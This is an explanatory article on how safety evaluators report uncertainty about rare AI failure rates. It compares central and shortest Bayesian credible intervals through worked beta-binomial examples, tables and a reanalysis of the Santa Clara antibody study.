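# Central or Shortest Intervals for Rare AI Failure Rates: What a Safety Evaluation Should Report

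## Why a few failures in many runs leave lopsided uncertainty

An AI safety evaluation runs a system a limited number of times under set conditions and counts how often it does something it should not, such as helping with a weapon or deleting files without permission. The failure rate is the long-run share of runs under those conditions in which the system fails in this way. A limited number of runs cannot determine that rate exactly, so a careful evaluator reports a range along with the count. Bayesian statistics describes uncertainty about an unknown quantity with a probability distribution. A credible interval is a range that contains a stated share of that distribution, usually 95%.

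Statisticians commonly choose a 95% range in one of two ways. The central interval leaves out 2.5% of the probability at each end, while the shortest interval is the narrowest range that holds 95%. The two are the same for a symmetric, single-peaked distribution, but for a system that fails rarely or never they have different upper limits, so the highest plausible failure rate depends on which interval is used.

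### A thousand runs

Our running example is an AI agent that does office work. Evaluators draw 1,000 tasks at random from a large pool and let the agent attempt each one from a fresh start. They grade a run as a fail if the agent sent customer data to an outsider, and as a pass otherwise. If they see zero, one or three failures, the observed failure rate is 0%, 0.1% or 0.3%, respectively.

The first result, zero failures, does not show that the agent never fails this way. The usual estimate, failures divided by trials, gives any failure not yet observed a probability of exactly zero. The same problem arises in medical trials where no patient suffers a given side effect, and in engineering with parts that have never broken. Colombi, Beraha and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design*, trace the standard warning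 to Hanley and Lippman-Hand, who stressed in 1983 that zero observed events do not justify a conclusion of zero risk.

The binomial model shows how much a count can reveal. Write θ for the failure rate, n for the number of runs and k for the number of failures. If every run fails with the same chance θ, and no run affects another, then the chance of exactly k failures is

C(n, k) θᵏ (1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to place k failures among n runs. For zero failures this shrinks to (1 − θ)ⁿ. An agent with a true rate of 0.5% would get through 1,000 runs without a failure only 0.7% of the time, so a clean result is strong evidence against a rate that high. At a true rate of 0.1% the chance of a clean result is 37%, and at 0.05% it is 61%. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, did this calculation for the sizes of public safety benchmarks. With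 520 prompts, the size of the AdvBench set of harmful requests, a model with a true harm rate of 0.1% has a 59.4% chance of a clean sheet. With 2,100 prompts the chance is still 12.2%.

A small positive count also constrains the true rate only loosely. Three failures in 1,000 runs occur about 22% of the time if the true rate is 0.3%, but also 6% of the time if it is 0.1% and 3% of the time if it is 0.8%.

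The reasoning above, including the example, assumes independent runs and correct grades. Near-duplicate prompts and grading mistakes violate these assumptions and change the range an evaluator should report.

### From a count to a distribution

The binomial model gives the chance of each failure count at a given failure rate, but an evaluator has the count and wants the rate. Estimating the rate with Bayesian statistics requires starting with a prior, a probability distribution for the failure rate before anyone sees the test data. Bayes' theorem multiplies the prior at each possible rate by the chance of the observed count at that rate, then rescales the results so that the total probability is 1. This gives the posterior, the distribution of the failure rate after the test.

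The arithmetic is easiest with a beta prior. A Beta(a, b) distribution has a density proportional to θᵃ⁻¹(1 − θ)ᵇ⁻¹, the same form as the part of the binomial formula that involves θ. *The Bayesian Way* (Sosa, Martínez and Cruz-Reyes, 2025) works through the multiplication of the prior by the binomial formula. The exponents add, so the posterior is Beta(a + k, b + n − k), with the k failures added to a and the n − k passes added to b.

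*Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (Kher, Wu and colleagues, 2025) applies this update to language models. One of its tests measures how often a model refuses each of 100 harmful prompts. The model can refuse a prompt on one run and comply on the next, so each prompt has its own unknown refusal rate and its own beta posterior. Only an infinite number of runs would remove the uncertainty about these rates.

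The running example uses the uniform prior, Beta(1, 1). Both exponents in its density are zero, so the density is flat, and before the test a failure rate between 80% and 81% is as probable as one between 0% and 1%. Few people would believe that of a commercial AI system, and other priors give a somewhat different range, but the uniform prior is easy to state and check.

- Zero failures and 1,000 passes turn Beta(1, 1) into Beta(1, 1001), whose density is 1001(1 − θ)¹⁰⁰⁰.
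- Three failures and 997 passes turn it into Beta(4, 998), whose density is proportional to θ³(1 − θ)⁹⁹⁷.

One failure gives Beta(2, 1000) in the same way.

### The shape near zero

After zero failures, the posterior density is highest at a rate of exactly 0 and falls from there. Half of the probability lies below 0.069%, a quarter between 0.069% and 0.138%, and an eighth between 0.138% and 0.208%. Each further step of about 0.07 percentage points halves the remaining probability, so higher rates become steadily less plausible, with no cutoff where they become impossible. The posterior has no similar tail on the low side because a rate cannot go below zero.

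The posterior's lopsided shape makes its mode, median and mean differ, although people often use them interchangeably as "the estimate". The mode is the rate where the density peaks, the median splits the probability in half, and the mean is the average rate over the posterior.

| Failures in 1,000 runs | Posterior | Mode | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Beta(1, 1001) | 0% | 0.069% | 0.100% |
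| 1 | Beta(2, 1000) | 0.100% | 0.168% | 0.200% |
| 3 | Beta(4, 998) | 0.300% | 0.367% | 0.399% |

With a uniform prior, the mode always equals the observed rate, while the median and mean are higher because of the long upper tail. The mean is about 0.1% even after 1,000 runs with no failures. Sosa and colleagues give a formula that explains this, in which the posterior mean is a weighted average of the prior mean and the observed rate, with weights of a + b and n. Here the prior mean is 50% with a weight of 2, and the observed rate is 0% with a weight of 1,000, so the posterior mean is 1/1002, or just under 0.1%.

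With three failures, the density peaks at 0.3% and is still lopsided. It falls to zero at a rate of 0%, which is 0.3 percentage points below the peak, but at 0.6%, the same distance above, it is still about 40% of its peak height. Roughly 65% of the probability lies above the observed rate, and 15% lies above twice that rate.

When failures are rare, the shape of the posterior depends far more on the number of failures than on the number of runs. For a fixed failure rate between 0 and 100%, the posterior approaches a symmetric bell curve as the sample grows, but only once the failures have become numerous. The standard measure of skewness, which is zero for a symmetric curve, is about 2 after zero failures in 1,000 runs, about 1 after three, and 0.05 after 300. A million runs without a failure would give a posterior a thousand times narrower than a thousand such runs would, but just as lopsided.

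### How the usual error bar breaks

Instead of computing a posterior, many evaluators take the observed rate, θ̂ ("theta-hat"), plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, where the standard error is the square root of θ̂(1 − θ̂)/n. This method relies on the central limit theorem, by which the average of many independent results approximately follows a bell curve. In *Position*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) argue against this practice in small language-model evaluations. They point out two ways the formula fails when the observed rate is near 0 or 1, both of which appear in the running example.

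With zero failures, θ̂ and its standard error are both 0, so the interval runs from 0% to 0%. Taken literally, this interval means that the agent definitely never fails, and it is the same after ten runs as after a thousand.

With one failure in 1,000 runs, the standard error is almost exactly 0.1%, and the 95% interval runs from −0.096% to 0.296%, even though a failure rate cannot be negative. With three failures, the interval still starts below zero, running from −0.039% to 0.639%. Bowyer and colleagues derive that the lower end is negative whenever the observed rate is under 1/(1 + n/1.96²), where n is the number of runs. For 1,000 runs this threshold is 0.38%, so it takes four failures to bring the whole interval into the possible range. On a real tool-use benchmark of 20 questions, they also found some intervals that extended outside 0–100% and others that had zero width.

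Cutting off the negative part of the range leaves two other problems. The formula centres a symmetric range on the observed rate, although the plausible rates extend further above it than below. It also computes the width from the observed rate, so an evaluation that by chance records too few failures gets both a low estimate and an error bar that is too narrow.

Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, worked out how this affects coverage, meaning how often, over repeated evaluations, the intervals from one method contain the true rate. For any fixed number of runs, the coverage of the standard-error interval falls towards zero as the true rate does, because more evaluations have no failures and wrongly report 0% to 0%. In the example, this happens in 37% of evaluations if the agent's true rate is 0.1%. Adding runs does not reliably improve coverage.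 At a true rate of 0.5%, the coverage of the nominal 95% interval climbs to 94.5% at 591 runs, then drops to 79.2% at 592. The interval for a single observed failure shrinks slightly as the number of runs increases, and at 592 runs its upper end falls just below 0.5%. From then on, every evaluation with exactly one failure misses the true rate.

### What the 95% refers to

The standard-error range is a confidence interval, which differs from a credible interval even when the two have the same endpoints. A 95% confidence interval comes from a method that, if evaluators repeated the whole test many times, would produce intervals containing the true rate at least about 95% of the time, whatever that rate is. The standard-error method is meant to do this but falls short for rare failures. A 95% credible interval has a 95% probability of containing the failure rate, given the binomial model, the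 prior and the observed count. People routinely interpret confidence intervals as if they were credible intervals. Morey, Hoekstra and colleagues (2015), in *The fallacy of placing confidence in confidence intervals*, call this the "fundamental confidence fallacy" and quote Jerzy Neyman, who created the theory of confidence intervals, on whether a computed interval has a 95% chance of containing the true value: "The answer is obviously in the negative." Their simplest counterexample is a method that compares two measurements and reports every possible number if the first is larger, and no number otherwise. It is right half the time, so it is a valid 50% method, but each output is either certain to contain the true value or certain not to. The misreading is common even among people with long research experience, according to the systematic review *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant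 results, and confidence intervals*. An evaluator who wants to write "there is a 95% probability that the failure rate is in this range" needs a credible interval, which requires a prior.

### Many ranges, one posterior

A posterior does not determine a single 95% credible interval. After zero failures in 1,000 runs, the posterior for the agent's failure rate is Beta(1, 1001). Leaving out the lowest 1% and the highest 4% of the probability gives a range from 0.001% to 0.321%. Leaving out the lowest 4% and the highest 1% gives a range from 0.004% to 0.459%. Leaving out the lowest 5% and nothing at the top gives a range from 0.005% to 100%, which is valid but too wide to be useful. All three are 95% credible intervals from the same data, model and prior, and there are infinitely many more because the excluded 5% can be split between the two ends in any proportion. The choice of split can change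 the top of the reported range by half or more.

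## How the two intervals are built and how far apart they lie

The central 95% interval leaves out 2.5% of the posterior probability at each end. In the shortest 95% interval, the split depends on the shape of the posterior, and after few or no failures nearly all of the excluded 5% lies above the interval.

### The central interval

F(θ) is the posterior probability that the failure rate is below θ. The central 95% interval runs from the posterior's 2.5% quantile L, where F(L) = 2.5%, to its 97.5% quantile U, where F(U) = 97.5%. Some authors call this interval "quantile-based" or "equal-tailed".

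With a uniform prior and k failures in n runs, the ends of the central 95% interval are the 2.5% and 97.5% quantiles of Beta(k + 1, n − k + 1). *Comparing Confidence Intervals for a Binomial Proportion with the Interval Score* (Hofer and Held, 2022) lists this formula alongside ten other ways of making an interval. Every statistics package can compute these quantiles, and so can Excel. For three failures in 1,000 runs, BETA.INV(0.025, 4, 998) and BETA.INV(0.975, 4, 998) give 0.109% and 0.873%.

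### The shortest interval

The shortest 95% interval minimises the width, U − L. Its ends have no simple formula in general, but they have a property that makes them easy to find.

Suppose an evaluator starts with the central 95% interval after one failure and tries to narrow it. Cutting 0.1% of the probability from the top shortens the interval a lot, because the density there is low and the 0.1% is spread over a wide range of rates. Adding 0.1% back at the bottom lengthens the interval by less, because the density there is higher. The interval still holds 95% of the probability but is now shorter. Repeating this swap keeps shortening the interval until the density is the same at both ends.

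Liu, Gelman and Zheng (2013), in *Simulation-efficient shortest probability intervals*, derive this with calculus. Let Δ be the probability left out below the interval, f the posterior density and Q the quantile function, so that Q(Δ) is the rate with probability Δ below it. The width is then Q(0.95 + Δ) − Q(Δ). The slope of a quantile function is 1 divided by the density, so the width changes with Δ at the rate

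1/f(U) − 1/f(L)

This is zero when f(U) = f(L). The minimum can also lie at the edge of the allowed range, where Δ is 0 or 5% and the interval excludes no probability on one side.

This suggests two algorithms. One solves for a pair of rates with equal density and 95% of the probability between them. The other searches directly for the value of Δ that gives the smallest width, as Kazin (2026), in *Precision and Decisiveness as Goals*, does for beta posteriors. For one failure in 1,000 runs, the search goes like this:

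| Probability left out below | Interval | Width |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5% (central) | 0.024% to 0.555% | 0.531 points |
| 1% | 0.015% to 0.500% | 0.485 points |
| 0.09% (shortest) | 0.004% to 0.475% | 0.471 points |
| 0% | 0% to 0.473% | 0.473 points |

Kazin also describes the shortest interval graphically, as the result of lowering a horizontal line from the peak of the posterior density curve. The line crosses the curve at two points, and the interval between them widens as the line descends. When that interval holds 95% of the probability, it is the shortest one that does. Every rate inside it has at least as high a density as every rate outside, which explains the common names "highest posterior density interval" (HPD) and "highest-density interval" (HDI).

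When the posterior is lopsided, some rates inside the central interval are less plausible than some outside it. Selesnick (1996), in *Confidence Limits in Poisson Statistics of Small Numbers*, points out that this happens because the density is higher at the interval's lower end than at its upper end. After three failures in 1,000 runs, it is about four times as high.

"Shortest" and "highest density" are equivalent only when the posterior has one peak. With two peaks, the highest-density set may be two separate pieces, while the shortest interval is always a single stretch. A uniform prior and a count of failures always give a single peak, so the two names are interchangeable for the running example.

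### Exact results after zero failures

Both intervals have short exact formulas only when the test finds no failures. The posterior density is then (n + 1)(1 − θ)ⁿ, and integrating it from θ to 1 gives the probability that the failure rate exceeds θ, which is (1 − θ)ⁿ⁺¹.

Because the density is highest at 0, removing anything from the low end would only make the interval longer. The shortest interval therefore starts at 0 and leaves out the whole 5% at the top. Setting (1 − U)ⁿ⁺¹ equal to 0.05 gives

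shortest: 0 to 1 − 0.05^(1/(n+1))

For the central interval, the probability above the lower end must be 0.975 and the probability above the upper end must be 0.025, which gives

central: 1 − 0.975^(1/(n+1)) to 1 − 0.025^(1/(n+1))

After 1,000 clean runs, the shortest 95% interval is 0% to 0.299% and the central 95% interval is 0.0025% to 0.368%. Sosa and colleagues derive the same formulas, but the numbers in their ten-run example do not match those formulas. For ten clean runs, the correct shortest interval is 0% to 23.8% and the correct central interval is 0.23% to 28.5%.

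The equal-density method does not work when there are zero failures. The density falls steadily as the rate increases, from 1,001 at a rate of 0 to about 50 at 0.299%, so no two rates have the same density. A program that looks only for equal densities will find no answer, and Hofer and Held therefore treat zero failures as a special case. A search over Δ works as long as it includes Δ = 0.

The top of the shortest interval is close to 3/n, known in medicine as the "rule of three". *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) applies the rule to an example in which 167 patients receive a new contrast agent for X-ray imaging and none has a serious reaction. The rule gives an upper value of 3/167, or 1.8%. With a uniform prior, the exact shortest interval is 0% to 1.77%, and the central interval is 0.015% to 2.17%. The top of the central interval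 is about 3.7/n.

The upper ends differ because the shortest interval has 5% of the probability above it and the central interval has 2.5%. Halving the probability above the upper end raises that end by 0.069 percentage points, from 0.299% to 0.368%. An evaluator who uses the central interval would need about 1,232 clean runs to report the same upper end that the shortest interval gives after 1,000.

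For the same reason, the gap is just as large at other levels, but it is proportionally larger at lower ones. The central interval's upper end is 15% higher than the shortest interval's at the 99% level, 23% higher at 95%, 30% higher at 90% and about 60% higher at 68%. Physicists often use the 68% level for error bars, and Selesnick tabulates both intervals for it.

### After a few failures

For one or more failures, a computer has to find the ends numerically, but a single table can cover tests of nearly any size. When failures are rare, the binomial model is almost the same as the Poisson model, in which the chance of k failures depends only on the expected number of failures, λ = nθ. With a flat prior, the posterior density of λ is

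λᵏ e^(−λ) / k!

The interval for λ does not depend on the number of runs, n, so an evaluator can look it up and divide both ends by n to get the interval for the failure rate.

| Failures | Shortest 95% interval for λ | Central 95% interval for λ | Probability below / above the shortest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 3.00 | 0.025 to 3.69 | 0% / 5.0% |
| 1 | 0.042 to 4.77 | 0.242 to 5.57 | 0.1% / 4.9% |
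| 2 | 0.30 to 6.40 | 0.62 to 7.22 | 0.4% / 4.6% |
| 3 | 0.71 to 7.95 | 1.09 to 8.77 | 0.6% / 4.4% |
| 10 | 4.98 to 17.61 | 5.49 to 18.39 | 1.3% / 3.7% |

For three failures in 1,000 runs, the table gives a shortest interval of 0.071% to 0.795% and a central interval of 0.109% to 0.877%. The exact beta posterior gives 0.071% to 0.792% and 0.109% to 0.873%, respectively, so the approximation introduces almost no error.

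Readers can check a row with a pocket calculator. For one failure, the density λe^(−λ) is about 0.04 at both 0.042 and 4.77, and the two ends of the shortest interval should have equal density. The probability above λ is e^(−λ)(1 + λ), which is 4.9% at 4.77.

Such checks are worth doing because printed tables can be slightly wrong. *Bayesian credible interval construction for Poisson statistics* (Zhu, 2008) tabulates shortest intervals for particle physics. Its entry for zero events matches the one above, and its entry for ten is within 0.01, but its interval for three events, 0.73 to 7.87, is a little too narrow. When physicists record three events and expect 0.5 of them to come from background sources, Zhu's interval for the signal is 0.23 to 7.36. An example in the documentation of the Python package pwkit (*Bayesian confidence intervals for count rates*) gives 0.222 to 7.402, and integrating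 the posterior directly confirms this wider range.

The upper ends of the two intervals move closer together in relative terms as failures accumulate. The central interval's upper end is 23% higher than the shortest interval's after no failures, 17% higher after one, 10% higher after three and 4% higher after ten. The absolute gap stays between 0.69 and 0.82 expected failures throughout the table. With very many failures, both ends of the central interval are about two-thirds of an expected failure above those of the shortest, but the intervals are then so wide that the shift is hard to notice.

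The lower ends differ far more in proportion than the upper ends do. After one failure in 1,000 runs, the central interval starts at 0.024% and the shortest at 0.004%, almost a sixfold difference. The absolute gap is only 0.02 percentage points, a quarter of the gap between the upper ends. After three failures, the ratio between the lower ends is about 1.5.

The last column of the table shows that the shortest interval gives the reader of a safety report a less reliable upper limit on the failure rate. After a test with no failures, the failure rate has a 5% probability of lying above the shortest interval, compared with 2.5% for the central interval. This imbalance shrinks slowly as the number of failures grows. After ten failures, the probability above the shortest interval is still almost three times the probability below it, and after 100 failures the split is about 2.9% above and 2.1%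 below.

### Reading the intervals off simulated draws

The formulas and the table cover a single count with a uniform prior. More complicated statistical models, such as one in which each type of task has its own failure rate, usually have no formula for the posterior. The evaluator then uses software to generate thousands of random draws from the posterior and estimates the interval from those draws.

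The central interval is again simple. With 1,000 draws sorted from lowest to highest, its ends are close to the 26th and the 975th.

Andrew Gelman's blog post *Shortest posterior intervals* describes a brute-force method for finding the shortest interval. Again with 1,000 sorted draws, the candidates run from the 1st draw to the 951st, from the 2nd to the 952nd, and so on, ending with the 50th to the 1,000th. The program computes the widths of all 50 and keeps the narrowest.

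This method has a flaw when the posterior peaks at the edge of the possible range. After a clean test, the true shortest interval starts at 0, but random draws from a continuous posterior are practically never exactly 0, so all 50 candidates start above it. Gelman fixes this by adding one more candidate, from 0 to the 950th draw. Liu and colleagues do much the same by adding 0 to the list of draws.

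Without this fix, the numerical error is tiny. After 1,000 clean runs, the lowest of 1,000 draws from the posterior is about 0.0001% on average. But the interval then excludes a rate of 0, which has the highest density, and a reader could think the test had ruled it out. The code in the R package BayesRS (2019) searches only among the draws, so a user who wants the boundary included has to add it.

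The extra candidate can also cause the opposite error. An agent that has failed once cannot have a failure rate of exactly 0, and the true shortest interval after one failure in 1,000 runs starts at 0.004%. But the search above showed that the 95% interval starting at 0 is only 0.002 percentage points wider. A simulation with 1,000 draws cannot reliably detect so small a difference, so it may well return the interval that starts at 0.

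More generally, the shortest interval is sensitive to random noise because the program picks the narrowest of many candidates, and so tends to pick one that is too narrow by chance. Liu and colleagues repeatedly took 500 draws from a standard normal distribution, for which the central and shortest intervals are identical. The typical error in each end was about 0.16 standard deviations for the brute-force shortest interval and 0.12 for the central one. Their method, which averages draws near each end, reduced the shortest interval's error to 0.12. Gelman later called that method "pretty complicated" and did not trust it in general.

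The simplest solution is to take more draws. Kazin cites John Kruschke, who popularised the highest-density interval in psychology, as recommending at least 10,000 for a 95% interval. With 1,000 draws after a clean test, the standard error is about 0.014 percentage points for the estimated 95% quantile and about 0.020 for the 97.5% quantile. The two intervals' upper ends differ by 0.069 points, so the difference would usually be detectable despite the noise, but its size would be uncertain.

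### Why "95%" is not enough

After zero failures, a central 90% interval leaves out 5% at the top, exactly as a shortest 95% interval does. Their upper ends are therefore identical. The same match occurs at other levels, as the results for 1,000 clean runs show:

| Level | Shortest interval | Central interval |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0% to 0.230% | 0.005% to 0.299% |
| 95% | 0% to 0.299% | 0.0025% to 0.368% |
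| 97.5% | 0% to 0.368% | 0.0013% to 0.437% |

Two evaluators with the same data, model and prior could thus both correctly report an upper end of 0.299%, one for a central 90% interval and the other for a shortest 95% interval. If both reported 95% intervals, one central and one shortest, their upper ends could differ by 23%. After a few failures, the upper ends of the central 90% and shortest 95% intervals are no longer identical but remain close. With three failures in 1,000 runs, the Poisson approximation gives 0.775% for the central 90% interval and 0.795% for the shortest 95% interval.

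Evaluators can easily leave the interval type unstated because software has a default. The `ci` function in the R package bayestestR returns a central 95% interval unless the user selects a highest-density or shortest interval. According to the bayestestR guide, other programs use different default levels, such as 90%. If a report says only "95% credible interval", the reader cannot tell which type the evaluator chose.

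Readers cannot always tell from the printed numbers which interval was used. After a test with no failures, the shortest interval starts at 0, but the central interval's lower end of 0.0025% also rounds to 0.00% at two decimal places. A printed range of "0.00% to 0.37%" could therefore be a central 95% interval or a shortest 97.5% interval. It could also be a 95% Clopper–Pearson interval, a widely used confidence interval that, in Hofer and Held's formula, runs from 0 to 1 − 0.025^(1/n) when there are no failures. To tell these apart, a reader needs the name of the method as well as the level.

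## The case for the shortest interval

Statisticians who prefer the shortest interval usually do so because it contains the most probable values of the unknown quantity and no other range with the same probability is narrower. The preference goes back at least to Box and Tiao (1973). In *Bayesian Inference in Statistical Analysis*, they discussed highest posterior density regions in general, then used them to give a Bayesian justification for the analysis of variance, a standard method of comparing group averages.

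### The density argument

The argument starts from the premise that a summary of a posterior should contain the most probable values, so no value outside the interval should be more probable than a value inside it. The university course slides *STA 721* introduce the highest-density region with this premise. SAS's software manual *Introduction to Bayesian Analysis Procedures* includes the resulting condition in its definition of the interval. "Probable" here refers to posterior density, since any exact failure rate has a probability of zero.

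The central interval violates this condition whenever the posterior is lopsided. Suppose a developer says its agent leaks customer data in 0.01% of tasks, and evaluators then see one leak in 1,000 runs. With a uniform prior, the central 95% interval is 0.024% to 0.555%, so an evaluator who rejects rates outside it would reject the developer's figure but accept 0.5%. Yet the chance of seeing exactly one leak in 1,000 runs is 9% if the true rate is 0.01% and 3% if it is 0.5%. The posterior density is proportional to these chances, so it is 2.7 times as high at 0.01% as at 0.5%. The shortest interval, 0.004% to 0.475%, includes 0.01% and excludes 0.5%.

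The psychologist John Kruschke has compared the two intervals as decision rules in a similar way. In one example, only 2% of the posterior lies below the value in question, so the central interval excludes that value even though its posterior density is high. In the other, 3% lies below the value, so the central interval includes it even though its density is low. Kruschke thinks the shortest interval gives the more sensible answer in both cases, but he does not call either rule correct.

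In a safety evaluation, wrongly dismissing a high failure rate is more serious than wrongly dismissing a low one. Wrongly dismissing 0.5% could lead a company to release a dangerous agent, while wrongly dismissing 0.01% would only make the agent look worse than it is. Density measures only how plausible each rate is, so it does not reflect this difference. Density also depends on the scale used for the rate.

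### The length argument

If two intervals have the same probability of containing the failure rate, the narrower one rules out more possible values. According to SAS, some statisticians prefer the highest-density interval for this reason.

For a rare failure, however, the shortest interval is narrower almost entirely because it excludes high failure rates. After 1,000 clean runs, switching from the central interval to the shortest adds 0.0025 percentage points at the bottom and removes 0.069 at the top, which doubles the probability that the true rate lies above the reported range. This is a good change if width matters equally throughout the range, but few readers of a safety report need to distinguish a rate of 0.001% from one of 0.003%, and many would want to know that 0.35% is still plausible.

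*2.6 Highest density regions*, a section of the textbook *Bayesian Statistics: An Introduction*, presents both arguments with a qualification. Its example is the age of a rock formation. Geologists who want to know whether the rocks are less than 400 million years old should calculate the probability of that. The textbook uses intervals for the more common situation in which "there are no limits of any special interest". An evaluator who has to decide whether a failure rate is below an agreed maximum does have such a limit.

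### After a clean test

The density argument is most persuasive when a test finds no failures. Kruschke's blog post *Why to use highest density intervals instead of equal tailed intervals* (2012) answers a reader who had data on bed sore cases in various hospitals. Many hospitals had no cases, but their published intervals started above zero, which puzzled the reader. Kruschke guessed that these were central intervals, which exclude zero even if the density is highest there.

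In the running example, the central interval after 1,000 clean runs starts at 0.0025%, or one failure in about 40,000 runs. A thousand clean runs cannot show that the agent fails at least that often, but a reader could easily think the evaluators had shown this. The central interval would start above zero even after a billion clean runs, so a lower end above zero is not evidence that the agent ever fails.

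The central interval excludes the lowest failure rates, which are the ones the test most supports. Under the uniform prior, the probability that the failure rate is below 0.0025% is 0.0025%. After the test it is 2.5%, about a thousand times higher. The rates between 0.299% and 0.368%, which the central interval includes and the shortest does not, also have a posterior probability of 2.5%, but the test raised their probability only about 36-fold.

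Liu and colleagues, including Andrew Gelman, "strongly prefer" the shortest interval when the density is highest at a boundary. They object that a central interval excludes a narrow range of values that the analysis strongly supports. Gelman later said that their motivating example was a well-known analysis of coaching programmes in eight schools. That analysis estimated how much the programmes' effects varied between schools, which could be close to zero but not below it.

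They note that highest-density intervals were the standard before statisticians relied on simulation, and suspect that central intervals became popular partly because they are easier to compute. This may explain the change in practice, but it does not show which interval is better, and they do not claim to have settled that question.

A lower end above zero can still be correct, though. Few evaluators believe that a commercial agent will never leak data. If its true failure rate is 0.02%, both intervals contain it, and the central interval correctly excludes zero. Under the uniform prior, a failure rate of exactly 0% has zero probability, however many clean runs the agent completes. The shortest interval therefore does not imply that the agent has some chance of being perfect, even though it includes zero. An evaluator who thinks the agent might never fail needs a prior that puts some probability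 on exactly zero.

Whether the shortest interval includes zero also depends on the prior. Kruschke points out that it can exclude zero after a clean test if the prior already excludes zero, and gives Beta(1.01, 1.01) and Beta(2, 10) as examples. The first is almost identical to the uniform prior, but its density falls to zero at a failure rate of exactly 0%. After 1,000 clean runs, the shortest interval therefore starts above zero, at a number with more than a hundred zeros after the decimal point. With the Beta(2, 10) prior, it starts at about 0.004%, which is higher than the lower end of the central interval under the uniform prior.

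The lower end of the central interval is misleading, but evaluators can easily fix this by adding a sentence to explain that the test found no failures.

### The Santa Clara antibody study

A dispute about coronavirus infections in California shows how much the choice of interval can matter. In early April 2020, a Stanford team tested about 3,330 residents of Santa Clara County for antibodies, and 50 of them, or 1.5%, tested positive. The published paper, *COVID-19 antibody seroprevalence in Santa Clara County, California* (2021), gives a 95% confidence interval of 1.1% to 2.0% for this share.

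That interval does not account for errors in the test. Gelman and Carpenter (2020), in *Bayesian analysis of tests with unknown specificity and sensitivity*, reanalysed the team's first report with a model that does. Write π for the share of people with antibodies, δ for the test's sensitivity (the chance that it detects antibodies in someone who has them) and γ for its specificity (the chance that it comes back negative for someone who does not). The expected share of positive tests is then

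πδ + (1 − π)(1 − γ)

The second term is the share of false positives, which matters a lot when the condition is rare. In the data behind the first report, 399 of 401 samples known to lack antibodies tested negative. This suggests a false-positive rate of 0.5%, enough to produce about 17 of the 50 positives. But a test with a false-positive rate of 1.5% would also give two or fewer false positives in 401 samples about 6% of the time, and that rate could produce all 50 positives even if no one had been infected.

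With uniform priors on all three quantities, Gelman and Carpenter obtained a shortest 95% interval for π of 0% to 1.8%. They chose the shortest interval because the posterior is asymmetric and cannot extend below zero. The Stanford team had first reported a range of 2.5% to 4.2% after adjusting for demographics, which implied 50 to 85 times as many infections as confirmed cases. Gelman and Carpenter concluded that the data did not support this claim.

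The choice of interval had little effect on that conclusion. In an earlier blog post, *Simple Bayesian analysis inference of coronavirus infection rate from the Stanford study* (2020), Gelman fitted the same model to the same data and reported a central interval of 0.1% to 1.9%. He called its positive lower end "just an artifact" of using a central interval. But either interval is enough to undermine the original claim, and both differ greatly from 1.1% to 2.0%.

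The study is also a weaker example of a peak at the boundary than it appears. In Gelman's output, the middle half of the posterior lies between 0.7% and 1.4%, well away from zero. Gelman and Vehtari (2022), in *Sensitivity and specificity in coronavirus testing*, reran the model with 10,000 draws per simulation chain and got a shortest interval of 0.09% to 1.84%, which excludes zero. Integrating the posterior directly gives a density at zero roughly 10–15% lower than at 1.84%, so the true shortest interval starts slightly above zero. An interval starting at exactly zero is almost as narrow, so simulation noise probably produced the zero in the published paper.

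Other changes to the analysis had much larger effects, as the results from Gelman's post and the later rerun show:

| Treatment of test errors | Interval type | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Ignored | Confidence | 1.1% to 2.0% |
| Estimated from the first report's data | Central | 0.1% to 1.9% |
| Estimated from the first report's data | Shortest (rerun) | 0.09% to 1.84% |
| Estimated from the second report's data | Central | 0.7% to 1.9% |
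| Allowed to vary between studies, weak prior | Central | 0.2% to 16.8% |
| Allowed to vary between studies, stronger prior | Central | 0.3% to 2.4% |

The second report had data on 3,324 samples without antibodies, up from 401, which made it much less likely that all the positives were false. This raised the lower end from 0.1% to 0.7%. The upper end of 16.8% comes from a model in which the test's accuracy can vary between studies. Only three studies had measured its sensitivity, too few to rule out, under this model, that the test had missed most infections in Santa Clara. Gelman thought such poor sensitivity was implausible and preferred the last row, which uses a stronger prior.

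By comparison, switching between the central and shortest intervals moves each end by less than 0.1 percentage points. The relative effect would be larger after a test with no failures, where the central interval's upper end is 23% higher than the shortest interval's. Still, an AI evaluator whose grader sometimes marks a harmless run as a failure has the same problem as the Stanford team, and changing the interval type will not solve it.

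The case also shows why a positive lower end can be reasonable. Santa Clara County had about 1,200 confirmed cases at the time, or roughly 0.06% of its population, so the true infection rate could not have been zero. Gelman and Carpenter acknowledge that nobody thought it was zero, but argue that the antibody data alone could not rule it out.

### Gelman's default

Gelman prefers the shortest interval only in cases like these. In *Shortest posterior intervals*, he wrote that the central interval was fine as the default output of Stan, the statistical software he helped develop, and that the shortest interval should be available as an option. Gelman and Carpenter switched to central intervals for a graph with a logarithmic scale, which has no boundary at zero.

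One reader of the post assumed that the density argument rested on Bayesian consistency, since a central interval can include one value and exclude another that is just as probable. Gelman replied that density depends on the scale, which makes the shortest interval hard to justify on those grounds. In his view, Bayesian theory does not justify reporting any interval, so "it's all about communication".

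On the Stan user forum, Gelman made a related point about decisions. Someone deciding whether to release an AI agent, for example, should weight the harms and benefits at each possible failure rate by the posterior probability of that rate. This calculation uses the whole posterior, and a 90% or 95% interval is never the answer to a decision problem. He compared intervals to graphs, which can help people understand a result but have no single correct form.

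*Probable Points and Credible Intervals* (Bååth, 2014) treats intervals as compact drawings of the posterior. A natural way to summarise a density curve is to mark its peak, which is the mode, and the range where it is highest, which is the shortest interval. However, Bååth finds it slightly odd that the mode can fall at the far left of a lopsided posterior. After 1,000 runs without a failure, this summary would be "0%, with a 95% interval of 0% to 0.30%", which could make the agent look safer than the test has shown. The median and central interval would give "0.07%, with a 95% interval of 0.003% to 0.37%".

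Bååth notes that these pairings are only conventions. An evaluator could report the median with the shortest interval, giving "0.07%, with a 95% interval of 0% to 0.30%". This avoids both a best estimate of zero and the false impression that the test detected a failure, but the interval's upper end is still lower than that of the central interval.

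## What happens when the rate is put on another scale

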